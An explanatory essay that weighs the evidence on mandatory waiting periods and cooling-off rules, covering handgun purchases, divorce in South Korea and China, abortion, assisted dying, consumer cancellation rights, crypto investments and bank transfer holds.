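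The estimated fall in gun suicides nearly vanished once the researchers allowed for whether suicides were already rising or falling in each state. They report this in the paper, but *The Case for Handgun Waiting Period Legislation* (Malhotra, Poliquin and Luca, 2020), a memo urging Vermont to pass a law, gives the 7 to 11 per cent reduction without that caveat.

The homicide result is more robust, but it is surprisingly large. If only a fifth of killers buy from dealers, a wait would have to stop most of that fifth to cut gun homicides by 17 per cent. A wait could also reduce the supply of second-hand guns by reducing sales of new ones, but that would probably take years, and gun homicides were already about 16 per cent lower in the first year after adoption. The estimate is also smaller when states are weighted equally instead of by population, so a few large states contribute much of it.

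### Separating the delay from the background check

In many states, the Brady Act introduced a waiting period and background checks on the same day, so any fall in killings could be due to felons failing the check rather than angry buyers calming down. Ludwig and Cook (2000), in *Homicide and Suicide Rates Associated With Implementation of the Brady Handgun Violence Prevention Act*, compared the states subject to the law with those exempt from it. The only significant change they found was a fall in gun suicides among people aged 55 and over, and they could not tell whether the waiting period or the checks had caused it.

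Luca and colleagues separated the effect of waiting periods from that of background checks by using states that gained a check but no new wait. By their own coding, there were only eight such states, including Colorado, Ohio and Utah. Before they accounted for checks, waits under the Brady Act were associated with 10 per cent fewer gun homicides, a difference that could have been due to chance. Accounting for checks raised the figure to 16 per cent and made it statistically significant. This adjustment depends on those eight states, so a few unusual years in them could have changed the result.

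Later changes in the law make it easier to separate the effect of waiting periods from that of background checks, because federal checks at licensed dealers have continued since 1998 whether or not a state has a wait. Wisconsin dropped its 48-hour wait in 2015 but kept the checks, and Oliphant (2022) found that suicides rose afterwards. Background checks cannot explain the rise, though this evidence comes from only one state.

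A delay can also make the background check more effective. Federal law lets a dealer hand over the gun after three business days even if the check is unfinished. Giffords, a gun control advocacy group, estimates that more than 3,500 ineligible people get guns this way each year. A seven-day wait would give officials more time to identify these buyers, but a three-day wait would not.

### The disagreement over homicide

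Edwards and colleagues found that purchase delays reduced gun suicides by 2 to 5 per cent between 1990 and 2013, which is within the limit suggested by suicides with recently bought guns. They found no significant change in homicides, even between intimate partners. Waits of a week or more were no more effective than shorter ones, as one would expect if most crises last hours, but the comparison is limited because few states changed the length of their wait.

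Several differences between the studies could help explain why the two teams disagree about homicide, but none explains it fully. Edwards and colleagues covered fewer years, but Luca and colleagues also found an effect during the Brady Act period, which falls within those years. Edwards and colleagues always adjusted for separate state trends, but Luca and colleagues still found an effect on homicide when they did the same. Edwards and colleagues also adjusted for accidental gun deaths, as a rough measure of how many guns people had. If waits prevent homicides by reducing the number of guns, this adjustment would hide part of the benefit.

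They also found that in 12 of 27 tests, lower past homicide rates predicted that a state would adopt a delay. Homicide trends in the adopting states may therefore have already been different before the law changed, which is a problem for both studies.

Koenig and Schindler (2023), in *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides*, studied a period when demand for guns changed but the laws mostly did not. After Barack Obama's re-election in November 2012 and the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School a month later, Americans rushed to buy guns, many because they feared new restrictions. Google searches suggested that interest rose about as much in states with purchase delays as in states without them. But handgun sales rose less in the states with delays, leaving them 7 to 8 per cent lower relative to the other states, according to Rozsa (2021), in *States that implemented gun control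 laws after Sandy Hook shooting had lower homicide rates*. Homicide rates were 2 per cent lower by the same comparison, and handgun killings accounted for the whole difference. Koenig and Schindler estimated that delays in every state would have saved about 200 lives in six months.

The 2 per cent figure is compatible with the 17 per cent figure because it measures only the extra difference that opened up during the surge and excludes any benefit the delay states already had. The introduction of background checks can't explain that extra difference, since dealers everywhere had been running them for years. However, Koenig and Schindler counted permit requirements as delays, and permits can cost from $10 to several hundred dollars, so some buyers may have been put off by the fee or the paperwork.

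The deaths also suggest that waiting periods work differently from how legislators usually describe. Most of these buyers had no plan to kill anyone. In Tilburg University's *'I'd like a handgun, please'*, Schindler argues that impulsive people go to the shop when they are upset and often don't return, so they have no gun at hand in a later argument. The women whose deaths the delays seem to have prevented would mostly have died at home after an argument, which fits Schindler's explanation but conflicts with Edwards and colleagues' finding on intimate partners.

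### Deaths prevented, postponed or moved

If a wait only postponed deaths by a few days, the yearly totals would hardly change, so if those totals fall, people are not simply acting as soon as the gun arrives. The University of Alabama at Birmingham, where Edwards works, reports that only about 10 per cent of people who survive a suicide attempt later die by suicide. This suggests that many crises do not return with the same force, although postponing an attempt is not the same as surviving one.

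People might also switch to another method of suicide. Edwards and colleagues found no significant sign of this, but the version of Luca and colleagues' analysis that includes state trends suggests that suicides by other methods rose enough to cancel any benefit. Arnold and Priestley (2025) estimate that waits reduce gun suicides by about 5 per cent and all suicides by 2 per cent (reported in ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*). Guns account for slightly more than half of American suicides, so a 5 per cent fall in gun suicides with no switching would lower the total by a little under 3 per cent. The estimated fall of 2 per cent therefore suggests that most of the people affected did not switch.

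Arnold and Priestley also found the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without a waiting period. A waiting period would help less near such a border because people could drive across it to buy a gun, whereas better mental health care or a stronger economy would not obviously help less there.

The largest recent estimate, and the least convincing, comes from *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* (Hadah, Compta and Saffouri, 2026), which used county records from 1959 to 2019 and found that waits reduced gun suicides by 12 per cent, or about 3,000 deaths a year. An earlier version (Compta and Hadah, 2025) found a smaller overall reduction that was not statistically significant. The new paper also reports that when states repealed their waits, gun suicides rose by 4.5 per cent and other suicides by 12.6 per cent. It is not obvious how repealing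 a wait would increase suicides by other methods, so something else was probably changing in those states.

Some of the figures for particular groups cannot be right as population rates. A fall of 14.4 deaths per 100,000 white people, described as 37 per cent, implies a starting rate of about 39. The overall result implies a starting rate of under 8 for the whole population. The two rates cannot both be right, because most of the population is white. Hadah and colleagues also find that each extra day of waiting helps, contrary to Edwards and colleagues, but that result comes from the same data.

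A 2005 review by Hahn and colleagues found the evidence on waits insufficient, according to Temple University. By 2020, *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information*, from the research organisation RAND, rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as moderate. RAND has reviewed gun studies for a decade, and the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review (RAND, 2026) draws on 207 studies. Napoletano (2026), in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, reports that both grades remain moderate, one step below the top, and that the evidence on gun homicides and on all suicides is limited. The grades reflect confidence in the evidence rather than the size of the effect. The best-supported figure is a 2 to 5 per cent reduction in gun suicides, while the effect on homicide could be anywhere from very small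 to substantial.

### People who need a gun quickly

A waiting period can delay people who want a gun for immediate protection, such as a woman whose former partner has threatened to kill her. Kopel, a lawyer who has written at length on gun control, concedes that a national waiting period would save at least one life. But he argues that it could make the country less safe overall by disarming law-abiding people and diverting police from other work.

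Nobody has good figures on how often threatened people are murdered while waiting to buy a gun. Napoletano reports that RAND found major gaps in research on defensive gun use. Total homicides provide indirect evidence, because they should rise if waiting periods lead to many such murders. Luca and colleagues found that they fell by about 12 per cent, and Edwards and colleagues found no significant change. Koenig and Schindler's results are the most relevant, since the drop they found was largely in killings of women at home, the people this objection to waiting periods is most concerned about.

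These totals could still include some deaths that a gun would have prevented, and they leave out assaults, rapes and the fear of waiting unarmed. Legislators could reduce the harm by exempting anyone with a court protection order, although many threatened people never get one.

### The court challenges

American courts are divided over whether these laws are constitutional. In August 2025 a federal appeals court concluded that New Mexico's seven-day wait probably violated the right to bear arms, in an opinion that Huffman (2026) quotes in *Waiting Periods Ruled Unconstitutional*. The judges decided that cooling-off periods did not fit any historical exception to that right. Under that test, better evidence about lives saved would not make the law constitutional. The gun-rights journalist Cam Edwards (2026) reports in *New Mexico's Gun Waiting Period Gets Shut Down in Federal Court* that a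 federal court halted the wait in November 2026.

A month earlier, the Supreme Court had declined to hear a challenge to Maine's 72-hour wait, according to Cam Edwards's *Supreme Court Turns Away Challenge to Maine's Waiting Period Law* (2026). The refusal left the law in force without settling whether such waits are constitutional.

Florida's attorney general announced in June 2026 that the state would stop enforcing its waiting period (Edwards, *Florida Attorney General Says State's Waiting Period Laws Are Unconstitutional*, 2026). In November a federal judge declined to end the law, even though the state had conceded that it was unconstitutional (Charles, *This State Admitted Its Gun Law Violated the Second Amendment*, 2026). Colorado was still defending its three-day wait in August (Knighton, *Colorado Makes Arguments Defending Waiting Period in Court*, 2026). Colorado falls under the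 same appeals court as New Mexico, so the reasoning in the New Mexico case threatens Colorado's law too.

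## Waiting periods for divorce, abortion and assisted dying

Researchers who study gun laws count deaths and have to guess what buyers were thinking. Records are better for divorce, abortion and assisted dying, because people usually apply, wait and then either go ahead or drop out. Some of those who drop out have reconsidered, but others wanted the same thing throughout and couldn't get to a second appointment.

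### Divorce in South Korea

Until 2005, a South Korean couple who agreed to divorce could be divorced within hours, or by the next day. The Seoul Family Court then introduced a one-week wait, which it later extended to three weeks, with a shorter wait for couples who took counselling. Most other courts followed on different dates. In June 2008 a national law set the wait at three months for couples with minor children and one month for everyone else. Judges can shorten or waive it in special cases such as domestic violence.

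In *Projection Bias in Divorce*, Lee (2010) used the different starting dates of the waiting periods to compare 54 courts between 2003 and 2008. Completed divorces fell by about 4.7 per cent, but filings did not change significantly, apart from a small rise just before a wait began. This suggests that the wait did not mainly deter couples from filing. The published version, *The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee, 2013), reports the same pattern.

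The 2010 draft also reports a fall of about 20 per cent under the longer national wait, but much of that may reflect postponed divorces. The divorce data stop in December 2008, six months after the law took effect, and a couple with children who filed in October could not have divorced before January. If every couple with children had waited three months instead of three weeks and none had changed their minds, more than a third of the divorces expected from these couples in those six months would still have been missing from the data.

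Lee's evidence that the wait stops impulsive divorces has a similar weakness. The fall in divorces was largest in August and September and absent from November to March. Lee suggests this is because people are more emotionally vulnerable in the summer heat. But the national wait began in late June, so divorces that it only delayed would also have been missing from the August and September figures.

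Wie and Kim (2015), in *Between Calm and Passion*, provide stronger evidence of reconsideration. They estimate that the wait caused a lasting fall of about 9 per cent in completed divorces. Filings did not change, but more couples cancelled them. Couples who had already lived apart or had a conclusive reason to divorce did not respond to the wait. If inconvenience alone made people give up, some of these couples should have given up too. The wait seems to have affected mainly people who were still undecided when they filed.

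Much longer waits can harm people who still divorce. *Can't Wait Any Longer?* (Wong, 2021) found that when American states cut their waiting periods to a year and a half or less, older people became more likely to remarry and younger people less likely. If remarriage is how many older women recover from the poverty that divorce can bring, long waits may preserve some marriages but make it harder for those women to recover.

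### China's 30 days

Since January 2021, China has required a waiting period for divorces by agreement. The New York Times (2021) quoted Long Jun, an expert who worked to include the rule in the civil code, complaining of couples who "would fight in the morning and divorce in the afternoon".

Either spouse can withdraw the application during the first 30 days, as Chambers' *Family Law 2026* (2026) explains. Both must then appear together at the registry within the next 30 days, or the application lapses and they stay married. Either spouse can therefore block the divorce by not appearing. A count of lapsed applications includes both couples who reconciled and couples in which one spouse blocked the divorce.

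Early counts could also overstate how many couples gave up. In Wuhan, 3,096 couples applied for divorce in January 2021, and 1,309 had divorced by 5 March. China Daily's *Cooling off period cooling off divorce rates* presents the other 58 per cent as having given up. But couples who applied in mid-January had until mid-March to come back, so many of that 58 per cent still had time left. In Guiyang, local authorities said roughly a quarter of couples dropped out, according to The Korea Times (2022).

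The first national figures also overstated the rule's effect. Caixin's *Divorces Fall by Half in China After ‘Cooling Off’ Rule Takes Effect* (2021) reports 296,000 registered divorces in the first quarter of 2021, down from 612,000 a year earlier. Nobody who applied under the new rule could divorce in January, so the quarter included only about two months of these divorces. Other couples had rushed to divorce before the rule took effect. China Digital Times reproduces an account of an engineer who paid a fixer $50 on 30 December 2020 to find her an appointment and got divorced the next morning.

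Registered divorces fell from 4.04 million in 2019 to 2.1 million in 2022, according to *The Impact of Divorce Cooling-Off Period on Registered Divorces* (2024). CGTN's *2025* (2026) reports that they had recovered to 2.743 million by 2025, still about a third below the 2019 level. The rise has continued slowly, from 1.331 million in the first half of 2025 to 1.383 million in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China registers 3.275 million marriages in H1, down 264,000 year-on-year* (2026).

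It is unclear how much of the fall in divorces is due to the waiting period. Marriages roughly halved between 2013 and 2022, leaving fewer couples to divorce, and the pandemic began a year before the rule took effect. *The Impact of Divorce Cooling-Off Period on Registered Divorces* attributes 2.6 million fewer divorces a year to the rule, more than the entire fall between 2019 and 2022. That estimate assumes that divorces would otherwise have kept rising, and it has no comparison group because the rule took effect everywhere at once.

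Some couples probably went to court instead, where the 30-day rule does not apply. Yicai Global (2025) reports that about 3.5 million divorces were finalised in 2024, while registered divorces numbered about 2.5 million a year. The difference suggests nearly a million court divorces, compared with about 650,000 in 2019.

### Waiting in a violent marriage

A lawyer quoted in the Hangzhou government's *Couples seeking divorce given some breathing space* (2021) defends the Chinese rule as a way to make couples think twice, and argues that disputes not settled calmly may end in violence. Critics of the rule think the wait is dangerous because it gives a violent spouse time and the power to block the divorce. China Digital Times translates a legal blog's account of a woman whose husband attacked her with a knife on the 27th day and forced her to withdraw. One commenter it quotes points out that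 a killing can't be undone, while a couple who regret divorcing can remarry.

The blog also claims large increases in injuries since the rule began but cites no study that readers could check. Individual cases show how the harm can happen, but not how common it is.

There is more evidence on delay in Chinese courts, where an abused spouse must go if the other spouse will not agree to divorce. Women bring more than 70 per cent of these petitions, according to To Vima's *Divorce is being politicized in China and trapping women in abusive marriages*. Judges routinely refuse them, and China Justice Observer describes a six-month cooling-off period as common. Michelson (2022), in *Fight or Flight*, found that domestic violence sometimes escalated to serious assault or murder after judges failed to protect the wife. *报警之后，家暴为何以死亡收场？* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports on a woman whose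 husband killed her after she called the police several times and twice sued for divorce without success.

These deaths followed court proceedings, so they are not direct evidence about the 30-day wait. But a husband who withdraws his agreement on the 29th day leaves his wife with only the slower route through the courts. Zhang and Zhang, in *The divorce cooling-off period in China*, find that people occasionally misuse the rule to delay a divorce. Korean judges can waive the waiting period for a victim of violence, but China's 30-day rule has no such exemption.

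### Abortion and the second trip

Supporters of waiting periods for abortion stress that it is a serious act that cannot be undone. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the US Supreme Court upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait, and the leading opinion found it reasonable to think that important decisions are more informed and deliberate after some time for reflection. People who regard the fetus as a person believe that a wait saves lives if it changes even a few minds. Opponents reply that most women have decided before they contact a clinic, and that the wait delays abortions, raises their cost and sometimes prevents them.

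American states have used two kinds of waiting period for abortion, so researchers can separate the effect of time to think from the effect of travel. Under the first kind, a woman can receive the required information by telephone or online and then make a single trip to the clinic. Under the second, she has to receive it in person, go home and come back. If time to think changes minds, both kinds should reduce abortions.

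The economist Caitlin Myers found that abortion waiting periods requiring only one trip to a provider had no substantial effect on abortions or births. Those requiring two trips raised second-trimester abortions by about 19 per cent, cut abortions overall by about 9 per cent and increased births by about 1.5 per cent. The effects were larger among young women and women of colour, and in counties that were poor or far from a provider. Myers concludes that the burden of the second trip explains these results better than cooling off does.

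The rise in births also suggests that most of the missing abortions did not take place in other states instead. The United States had roughly one abortion for every five births in the 2010s, so 9 per cent fewer abortions would mean a little under 2 per cent more births, close to what Myers found. A wait that requires only one trip can still cause harm, however. IZA's *The burden of mandatory waiting periods for abortions*, which summarises the research, reports that longer waits also create substantial obstacles.

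Tennessee required women to receive counselling in person at least 48 hours before an abortion. In *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion*, Lindo and Pineda-Torres (2021) estimate that this raised the share of abortions in the second trimester by 48 to 73 per cent. The total number of abortions also appeared to fall, but the evidence for that was less conclusive. They calculate that the law added as much as $929 to the cost for some women. Tennessee has since banned almost all abortions, but the study still shows that a short legal delay can have large effects.

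The 48-hour wait probably moves so many abortions into the second trimester because the actual delay is longer: clinics have few appointments, and women can't always take the first one. Sarah Roberts and colleagues (2016) observed this in Utah, which required an in-person visit at least 72 hours before an abortion. An average of eight days passed between that visit and the abortion.

Roberts and colleagues recruited 500 women at that first visit and interviewed 309 of them three weeks later. By then 86 per cent had had an abortion and 8 per cent no longer wanted one. Most of the rest had miscarried, had found that they weren't pregnant or were still trying to get an abortion. Those who no longer wanted one tended to have been more conflicted at the first visit. The 8 per cent includes women who would have changed their minds without a legal wait, and the study had no comparison group to show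 how many. The figure is also uncertain because nearly two-fifths of the women did not complete the later interview.

### Assisted dying

Laws on assisted dying often require a person to repeat a request after some days, or to wait between signing it and receiving help to die. These rules are meant to ensure that the wish is lasting. Someone who has just received a terminal diagnosis may be in shock, and someone in severe pain may feel differently after better treatment. A wait also gives a relative time to arrive, or a palliative care team time to try something else.

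Supporters of waiting periods have some evidence that the will to live can vary a great deal. In *Will to live in the terminally ill* (1999), Harvey Chochinov and colleagues asked 168 cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-point scale. Ratings typically changed by less than ten points over 12 hours, but each patient's largest 12-hour change averaged about 33 points. The patients had not asked for an assisted death, and the wishes of people who do may be steadier.

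Canada originally required ten days between a signed request and the death, though clinicians could shorten this if the patient was about to die or lose the capacity to consent. In 2021 Parliament removed the wait for people whose natural death was reasonably foreseeable. Clinicians and families had told the government that these patients had usually thought about the decision for a long time before signing, so the wait only prolonged their suffering. Some patients had refused pain relief because they feared it would leave them too confused to give their final consent.

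Health Canada's figures for 2019, when the ten-day wait still applied, support the claim that most applicants had already decided. Of 7,336 written requests, patients withdrew 263 (3.6 per cent). Another 1,113 patients died before they could have an assisted death, about four times as many as withdrew. The wait does not explain all of these cases, because assessments also take time and some people asked only in their last days.

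Parliament's 2021 law added a minimum of 90 days between the start of the first assessment and the assisted death, but only for people who are not near death. These applicants may have decades to live, and the 90 days give clinicians time to find out whether treatment or support could relieve their suffering.

Oregon kept its waiting period but allowed exceptions. Its original law required 15 days between a patient's first and second spoken requests for lethal medicine. Since 2020, doctors have been able to waive this wait for patients likely to die before it ends, and about a fifth of those who received prescriptions in the first year had a waiver. Patients take the medicine themselves, so they can still reconsider after the wait ends, and about a third of those who obtain the medicine never take it. The wait therefore matters less than in Canada, where a clinician nearly always administers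 the drug.

Other legislatures have chosen very different lengths:

| Place and start of rule | Usual minimum wait | Wait for people close to death |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2002 | None | None |
| Belgium, 2002 | One month if death is not expected soon | None |
| Spain, 2021 | 15 days between requests | Shorter if the person may soon lose capacity |
| Austria, 2022 | 12 weeks | Two weeks |
| California, 2022 | 48 hours between spoken requests | The same, as only terminally ill people qualify |

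California previously required a 15-day wait for assisted dying. Washington State cut its wait from 15 days to seven in 2023, and newer American laws have started with short waits. In December 2025, Illinois's governor signed a law requiring five days between spoken requests, and New York's governor agreed to a law requiring five days between writing the prescription and filling it.

### How many people are undecided

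In all these cases, much depends on how many people are still undecided when the clock starts. Suppose that a wait leads a share *s* of applicants to a better decision, that each of them gains *B*, and that the wait costs the average applicant *C*. It does more good than harm only if

*s* × *B* > *C*.

For the Korean wait to do more good than harm, each couple who stayed together because of it must gain more than 11 times what the average couple loses by waiting. This assumes that the 9 per cent fall in divorces consists entirely of couples who were right to stay together. The corresponding figure for Utah is about 12, if the wait changed the minds of all of the 8 per cent who no longer wanted an abortion and all of them chose better as a result. Both percentages are generous estimates of how many people benefited, because some would have reconsidered anyway and others may have given in to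 pressure.

The same calculation helps to explain why Canada treats people near death differently. If 3.6 per cent of people withdraw, the benefit to each of them has to be about 28 times the harm of the wait to each person for the wait to be worthwhile. If a day of waiting in severe suffering does as much harm as a day of regained life does good, each person who withdraws after a ten-day wait has to gain about 280 good days. Few people in their last weeks could gain that much, but someone with 30 years left could. Those who think a mistaken death is a far graver wrong than a prolonged illness will reject this way of weighing days, and may want the wait even if only 3.6 per cent withdraw.

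Averages can also hide how much more a waiting period harms some people than others. A month matters little to a couple who already live apart and agree about everything, but a woman whose husband beats her may be in danger throughout it. A second clinic visit is likewise harder for people who live far away or have little money. Exemptions for violence and imminent death, and counselling by telephone, would help some of the people harmed most without shortening the wait for those who are unsure.

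A legislature can also start the waiting period earlier. Austria counts its 12 weeks from the first medical consultation rather than from the final paperwork, so a patient who has been discussing the decision with doctors for three months has already completed the wait.

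## Cancellation rights and delayed payments

For ordinary purchases, lawmakers usually give buyers a right to cancel instead of imposing a waiting period. The alternative is opt-in, where the sale lapses unless the buyer later confirms it. Both designs can give buyers the same choice and the same number of days to make it. Most buyers do nothing, in which case the sale stands under a cancellation right but lapses under opt-in.

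*Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (Sovern, 2014) describes how the US Congress replaced a proposed waiting period with a right to cancel, with hardly any discussion. In 1968 the House voted to make lenders disclose the terms of a home-secured loan three days before the borrower signed. The committee that merged the House and Senate bills instead gave borrowers three days after signing to cancel, and gave no reason for the change. In 1970 the National Consumer Law Center drafted a model law under which doorstep buyers would owe nothing until they confirmed the purchase in writing, but cancellation rights became the standard remedy.

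### Three days in America, 14 in Europe

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held hearings on door-to-door selling in 1971. Its rule, which took effect in 1974, gives buyers until midnight on the third business day after the sale to cancel. Witnesses at the hearings described salesmen who posed as survey takers and stayed until the householder signed just to get rid of them. One encyclopaedia company's script presented the books as a gift and charged for keeping them up to date. Buyers at home couldn't walk away as they could in a shop, and in those days they couldn't compare prices from there either.

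The European Union's 14-day right to cancel has applied since June 2014 to sales made away from the trader's premises or at a distance, such as online. According to Mankowski, its aims include protecting people from surprise at the door and from buying goods unseen. For goods, the 14 days therefore start at delivery. If the seller fails to tell the buyer about the right, it lasts up to a year longer.

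When a cancellation period starts can matter more than how long it lasts. In a 1981 survey for the FTC, about 82 per cent of buyers said their order arrived after the three-day period had ended. They had time to calm down, but not to try the product before their right to cancel expired. Mankowski's figures for Europe fit this, with far more withdrawals in parts of distance selling than elsewhere. Some of those withdrawals probably come from people who order two sizes of shoe intending to return one.

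### Why so few people cancel

In 2010 Sovern's research assistants telephoned 1,875 American businesses, mostly home-improvement contractors. Only 200 agreed to answer questions, and 155 of those businesses gave customers written notice of a right to cancel. Thirty-five per cent of the 155 said that customers never cancelled within the three days, and another 29 per cent said that fewer than 1 per cent did. Only 3 per cent reported a cancellation rate of 10 per cent or more.

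Customers seemed to cancel more often when sellers told them about their right to cancel in person as well as in writing. Among sellers who gave only a written notice, 53 per cent had no cancellations, against 27 per cent of those who also mentioned the right in conversation. Many people sign contracts without reading them, and hearing about the right from the seller may make using it feel acceptable. One contractor avoided the subject because "psychologically you may induce a cancellation".

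The comparison relies on sellers' own estimates, and nearly nine in ten businesses declined to take part. Firm size could also explain part of the gap, because a contractor with 5,000 customers is more likely to have had at least one cancellation than a contractor with 20. But sellers who mentioned the right to cancel were more than twice as likely to report that over 1 per cent of customers cancelled, and firm size explains that difference less easily.

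The 1981 survey mostly suggests that few people cancel because most are satisfied. None of the more than 1,400 consumers surveyed had used the FTC's rule, but 78 per cent of the buyers were very satisfied and only seven people were unhappy before the goods arrived. Many knew about the right to cancel, which 43 per cent mentioned without prompting. Most of the 28 less satisfied buyers took no action. When asked why, 63 per cent said they "weren't that dissatisfied", though 27 per cent thought that acting would do no good and 27 per cent didn't want to offend the salesperson. Each of these percentages represents only a handful of answers.

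Other evidence suggests that dissatisfied buyers rarely use their right to cancel. Michigan's consumer council told the FTC that it had received 68 complaints about doorstep sales in a year, and that only seven of those customers had asked the seller to cancel within three business days. Australia gives people ten business days to cancel after an unsolicited sale. In July 2026 the country's competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC, published a review of such sales. Its *Misleading and high pressure unsolicited sales practices widespread* reports that about 40 per cent of people who had bought this way in the previous two years regretted it. Buyers reported that only 63 per cent of salespeople had told them about the right to cancel. Some of the regret must have come after the ten days, when solar panels broke or bills arrived. Even so, if Australians cancel as rarely as the American contractors'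 customers did, many people are keeping purchases they regret.

Some evidence supports Mankowski's view that the right disciplines honest sellers even when few buyers use it. Officials in several American states told the FTC that complaints had dropped sharply after their states introduced cancellation rights. Sovern doubts that the deterrent is strong, because a seller who pressures everyone and loses one sale in a hundred still gains overall. More than four-fifths of the businesses that answered a question about costs said the right had cost them little or nothing. This suggests that the rule burdens honest sellers only slightly, but also that it gives dishonest ones little reason to change.

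### What happened when people had to opt in

Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* describes an online experiment with 759 people that he and Josh Newton ran at Deakin University in Australia. One group could change their initial choice by getting in touch during a cooling-off period. A second group had to get in touch to confirm their choice. A third group also had to confirm their choice, but someone contacted them to ask whether they wanted to.

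*New research shows cooling off doesn't work* (Consumer Action Law Centre, 2016) reports that nobody in the first two groups changed their initial decision, while 30 per cent of the third group switched to the alternative. The centre, an Australian advocacy group that commissioned the research, took this as evidence that opt-in may protect people far better than cooling off.

The results suggest that people reconsider when somebody asks them to. Opt-in without a reminder changed no more minds than cooling off did. Harrison nevertheless proposes that a contract signed at home should lapse unless the buyer contacts the company 24 to 48 hours later, and that the company should be barred from contacting the buyer before then. This is close to what the second group faced, and apparently none of them got in touch. If real buyers were equally passive, the rule would cancel nearly every doorstep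 sale, including the ones people wanted. But a family that wants solar panels has more reason to make a call than someone filling in a survey, so the experiment can't show how many sales buyers would confirm.

Harrison suggests several reasons why people stick with a purchase. One is that people, out of inertia, put off the call to cancel until the deadline has passed, whatever they think of the product. Another is that owning something makes people value it more. In a 1990 experiment, Kahneman and two colleagues gave mugs to some students, who wanted about twice as much money to give up their mug as other students would pay for one. People also like to be consistent, and cancelling means admitting a mistake, perhaps to a spouse who had doubts from the start.

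Under opt-in, inertia works against the sale, because it favours whichever outcome requires no action. Ownership should matter less, because the buyer doesn't have the product yet. But the wish to be consistent could still lead someone to confirm a contract they signed under pressure. The experiment does not separate these causes, so lawmakers can't use it to estimate how many pressured buyers would opt in anyway.

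A cancellation right can help a salesperson close a sale. In The New Daily's *‘Telemarketers are using cooling-off periods against us’* (2016), Harrison accuses telemarketers and door-knockers of using the right to push people into unnecessary purchases, presumably by telling them they can always change their minds. One contractor in Sovern's survey told hesitant customers about the right so that they would know they had options. In Hong Kong, where many cooling-off periods are voluntary, the Consumer Council found in 2018 that some salespeople offered one to attract customers and then persuaded them to start using the service at once, which ended their right to cancel under some contracts.

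The ACCC now recommends replacing Australia's cooling-off period with an opt-in rule. Buyers would have to confirm the purchase within a set time, separately from the sales conversation, before the seller could take any payment. Consumer groups wanted a ban on unsolicited selling instead. In *ACCC releases blistering report on harms but falls short*, Consumer Action Law Centre objects that opt-in still relies on salespeople with a history of breaking the law. A salesperson who pressures someone into signing on Monday could pressure them into confirming on Wednesday, unless the confirmation went through someone else.

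### Waiting before an investment

A cancellation right would not suit an investment whose price changes by the hour, because buyers could keep it if the price rose and return it if the price fell, leaving the seller with the loss. For this reason, EU law excludes purchases whose price depends on financial markets from the 14-day cancellation right.

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority makes people wait at least 24 hours before they first invest in cryptoassets with a particular firm. The rule began in October 2023, although firms could take until January 2024 to build the necessary systems. The wait starts when a person asks to see an investment offer, and afterwards they must confirm that they still want to see it before they can invest. An investor who had already decided may pay a higher or lower price than they would have without the wait.

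The regulator introduced risk warnings, a test of whether customers understood the product and a ban on sign-up bonuses alongside the wait. A fall in the number of new investors would therefore not show the effect of the wait alone. The wait also doesn't bind overseas websites that ignore British rules.

Hong Kong uses both waiting periods and cancellation rights for complex investments. In 2018, according to the Hong Kong Consumer Council, banks had to give certain customers at least two days before they bought some complex products. Issuers of some similar products had to let investors cancel for at least five business days after ordering.

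### Holding a bank transfer

Fraud gives banks a more urgent reason to delay payments. A thief can move stolen money through several accounts within minutes, so a right to cancel afterwards may come too late. The main rules and proposals differ in how long they hold the money and in what happens if the customer does nothing:

| Rule | Start | Maximum delay | If the customer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
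| UK, suspicious payments | October 2024 | Four business days | The bank decides |
| Singapore, police restriction orders | July 2025 | 30 days, renewable | The restriction stays until it ends |
| India, April 2026 proposal | Dropped | One hour | The payment goes through |
| India, November 2026 draft | Proposed for July 2027 | One hour | The payment goes through only if a trusted person approves |

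UK banks previously had to complete most payments by the end of the next business day. They may now take up to three business days longer if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to contact the customer or somebody else, such as the police. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges it causes. This covers a late-payment fee, but not the loss of a house that the seller sells to another buyer during the delay. Researchers can't isolate the effect of these holds from national fraud figures, because the UK also began requiring banks to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud in October 2024.

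Singapore's law lets the police, as a last resort, order banks to restrict the accounts of people who insist on paying suspected scammers despite warnings from their bank, their family and the police. Since October 2025, the country's main banks have also delayed for 24 hours, or rejected, online transfers that would quickly take more than half the money out of an account with at least S$50,000. This could also delay or block a transfer by a saver buying a flat.

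India has repeatedly changed its position on delaying payments. The number of payment frauds reported there rose from 260,000 in 2021 to 2.8 million in 2025, according to a discussion paper that the Reserve Bank of India published in April 2026. The amount lost rose much faster, from 5.5 billion to 229 billion rupees. But losses hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so if they fall after new rules begin, the rules may not be the only cause.

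The Reserve Bank of India proposed that the payer's bank hold transfers above 10,000 rupees (about $108) for an hour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes 1-hour Delay For High Value Digital Transactions To Curb Fraud*. Electronic Payments International reported that the delay would have given customers time to cancel and that payments to merchants would have been exempt. Moneylife's *RBI’s Proposed Digital Payment Safeguards* says the delay would have applied to transfers to new recipients, so people who pay the same landlord every month would not have had to wait.

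A one-hour delay would do little against some of the worst frauds. In a "digital arrest", criminals pose as police officers on a video call and frighten the victim into sending money. The victim will not cancel the payment if, an hour later, they are still on the call and still believe the caller. Between January and August 2026, these frauds led to more than 21,900 complaints involving over 6.47 billion rupees, according to Business Standard's *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability* (2026). That is about 295,000 rupees per complaint.

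The central bank's November draft left out the one-hour delay, according to Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026). Customers could instead set their own payment limits, turn off particular payment methods or use a "stop switch" to block new payments from the account. They could also name a trusted adult to approve transfers above an amount they choose. The bank would cancel any such transfer that this person did not approve within an hour, Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes ‘Trusted Person’ Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reports.

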